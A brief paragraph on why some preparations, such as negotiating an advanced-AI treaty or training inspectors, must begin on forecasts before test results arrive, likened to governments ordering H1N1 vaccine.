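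Some preparations take so long that they have to begin before a test result is available. Countries might need years to negotiate a treaty on advanced AI or train enough inspectors to enforce it, so they would have to start based on a forecast and accept that they might be early. Governments had the same problem when they ordered H1N1 vaccine.
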